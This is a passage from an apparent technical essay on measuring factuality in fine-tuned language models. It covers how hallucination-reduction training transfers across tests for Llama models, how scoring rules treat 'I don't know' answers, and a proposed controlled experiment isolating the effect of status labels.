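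| Test | Llama 2 7B, before | Llama 2 7B, after | Llama 3 8B, before | Llama 3 8B, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biographies | 82.1 | 82.9–89.2 | 86.4 | 82.8–91.9 |
| Long answers on open topics | 60.4 | 61.3–64.3 | 69.1 | 68.1–72.3 |
| Questions with a false premise | 23.0 | 34.5–44.0 | 82.9 | 47.3–85.8 |
| Short questions about people | 68.1 | 60.9–67.4 | 74.3 | 56.2–74.0 |

A developer who tested only biographies would have missed the changes on other tasks. Accuracy on short questions fell in all ten cases, although these questions were also about particular people. Long answers on other topics improved by 4 points at most. On false-premise questions, Llama 2 got much better with every method, and Llama 3 got much worse with four of the five. Yuan and colleagues understate these changes when they summarise the results outside biographies as small gains or losses.

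Yuan and colleagues' explanation is that the training was too superficial to change the models' behaviour on other subjects. As evidence, they counted how often a trained model chose a token that the original would not have ranked first. This happened about a third as often on open topics as on biographies. The explanation fits the long answers, but it can't easily account for Llama 3's loss of up to 36 points on questions with false premises, which is a large change in behaviour. The count did not include those questions.

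To fix this, they added training pairs in which the model judges whether a single fact is true or false. With DPO, this raised Llama 3's average over the four tests from 72.6 to 76.2, still below its 78.2 before any of the training. With another method, the average reached 81.9. Adding more of the original biography pairs didn't help, and it sharply lowered accuracy on the short questions.

Gains from other training data may carry over better to new subjects. *The Curious Case of Factuality Finetuning* concludes that its approach can lower hallucination rates across subjects. However, Gemma's gains from HypoTermInstruct were large on invented terms and tiny on biographies.

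### What "I don't know" is worth

Scoring rules differ most on how they treat a model that declines to answer. Suppose a right answer earns 1 point, a wrong answer costs c points and "I don't know" earns nothing. A model that is right with probability p expects p − c(1 − p) points from answering, so answering pays whenever

`p > c / (1 + c)`

Under plain accuracy, c is zero, and even a wild guess scores better on average than admitting ignorance. If developers choose among models by accuracy alone, they will tend to choose the ones that guess. With c = 1, a model should answer only if it is more than 50 per cent sure, and with c = 3, only if more than 75 per cent sure.

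| Test | Credit for "I don't know" | When a guess improves the expected score |
|---|---|---|
| TruthfulQA, written answers, truth only | Full | Never |
| TruthfulQA, two options | Not an option | Always |
| Liu and Sajda's five options | Half | When more than 50% sure |
| Plain accuracy on short questions | None | Always |
| Accuracy with a 3-point penalty for errors | None | When more than 75% sure |

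(Liu and Sajda's half point follows from the counts they report for five of their seven models.)

A method that makes a model more cautious will therefore score very well on the first of these tests and poorly on plain accuracy, while one that encourages guessing will do the reverse. *TruthfulQA* reports a second score for written answers to deal with this. GPT-3's 58 per cent came from a prompt that encouraged truthfulness, and only 21 per cent of its answers were both true and informative. Another 37 per cent were true but gave little or no information. Different prompts changed the share of true answers considerably but hardly affected the share that were both true and informative.

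Reporting right, wrong and declined answers separately lets readers choose their own penalty for wrong answers instead of relying on a single one. A suitable penalty depends on the use, since a wrong dose in a medical answer does more harm than a wrong date in a pub quiz.

Having models write their answers also removes the clues that come with options. Chandak and colleagues recommend showing the model only the question and having a second model check its answer against a reference. They tested this on mathematics problems, where software can verify the results. A checker with 1.7 billion weights agreed with the software almost perfectly (0.97 on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance). The tested model's multiple-choice marks agreed poorly (0.26), mostly because it picked correct options it could not have produced itself. The method needs questions with one clear answer, so it suits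 dates and boiling points better than many of TruthfulQA's questions.

### A trial that isolates the label

To find out what a label contributes, a developer could fine-tune the same model on five versions of one dataset. The questions, responses, their order and the number of training steps stay the same. Only the text before each response changes, and the loss excludes that text in every version. The labels might read "Status: established fact", "Status: disputed" and "Status: unsupported".

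| Version | Text before the response | What a lead for the true labels would mean |
|---|---|---|
| Plain | None | Adding the labels helped somehow |
| True labels | The correct status | – |
| Shuffled labels | The same labels, dealt out at random | It matters that each label is on the right example |
| Nonsense labels | One made-up word for each status, used consistently | The meaning of the words matters |
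| Length-matched text | The same neutral sentence every time, as long as a label | The gain needs more than extra text |

The nonsense labels sort the examples exactly as the true ones do. If they work equally well, as random strings did in place of web addresses in pre-training, the model has benefited from the sorting and not from words such as "established". The neutral sentence controls for the small gain that Fan and colleagues got from meaningless tokens. Shuffled labels could do worse than plain text because they are misleading, so true labels should beat the neutral sentence as well as the shuffled labels. For labelled reasoning, the plain version should remove only the headings, because removing the reasoning would also remove facts.

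Each version needs several seeds. Five seeds for each of the five versions would make 25 training runs, far fewer than the 800 in the HypoTermInstruct study. Using the same seeds for every version makes the comparison more precise. The developer should choose settings and saved models using questions that are not in the final test, and name the main test and the main comparison before seeing any results.

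The number of test questions needed depends on the smallest gain worth detecting. If two models differ on about 17 per cent of questions, as in the example with 139 changes, about 530 questions give an 80 per cent chance of detecting a 5-point gain at p < 0.05. Detecting a 2-point gain takes about 3,300 questions, four times as many as TruthfulQA has. Neither figure accounts for variation between runs.

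TruthfulQA could still be one of the tests, preferably with written answers. Short questions about obscure facts would test recall, and questions about a supplied document would test grounding. Biographies would show whether the model avoids errors by making fewer true claims, provided the results include the numbers of supported and unsupported claims. Questions with false premises should be included because of what happened to Llama 3. All the models should first answer without labels, since most users will ask that way. The labelled models should then answer with the best label and again with a wrong one, to test whether the gain depends on someone choosing the right label.
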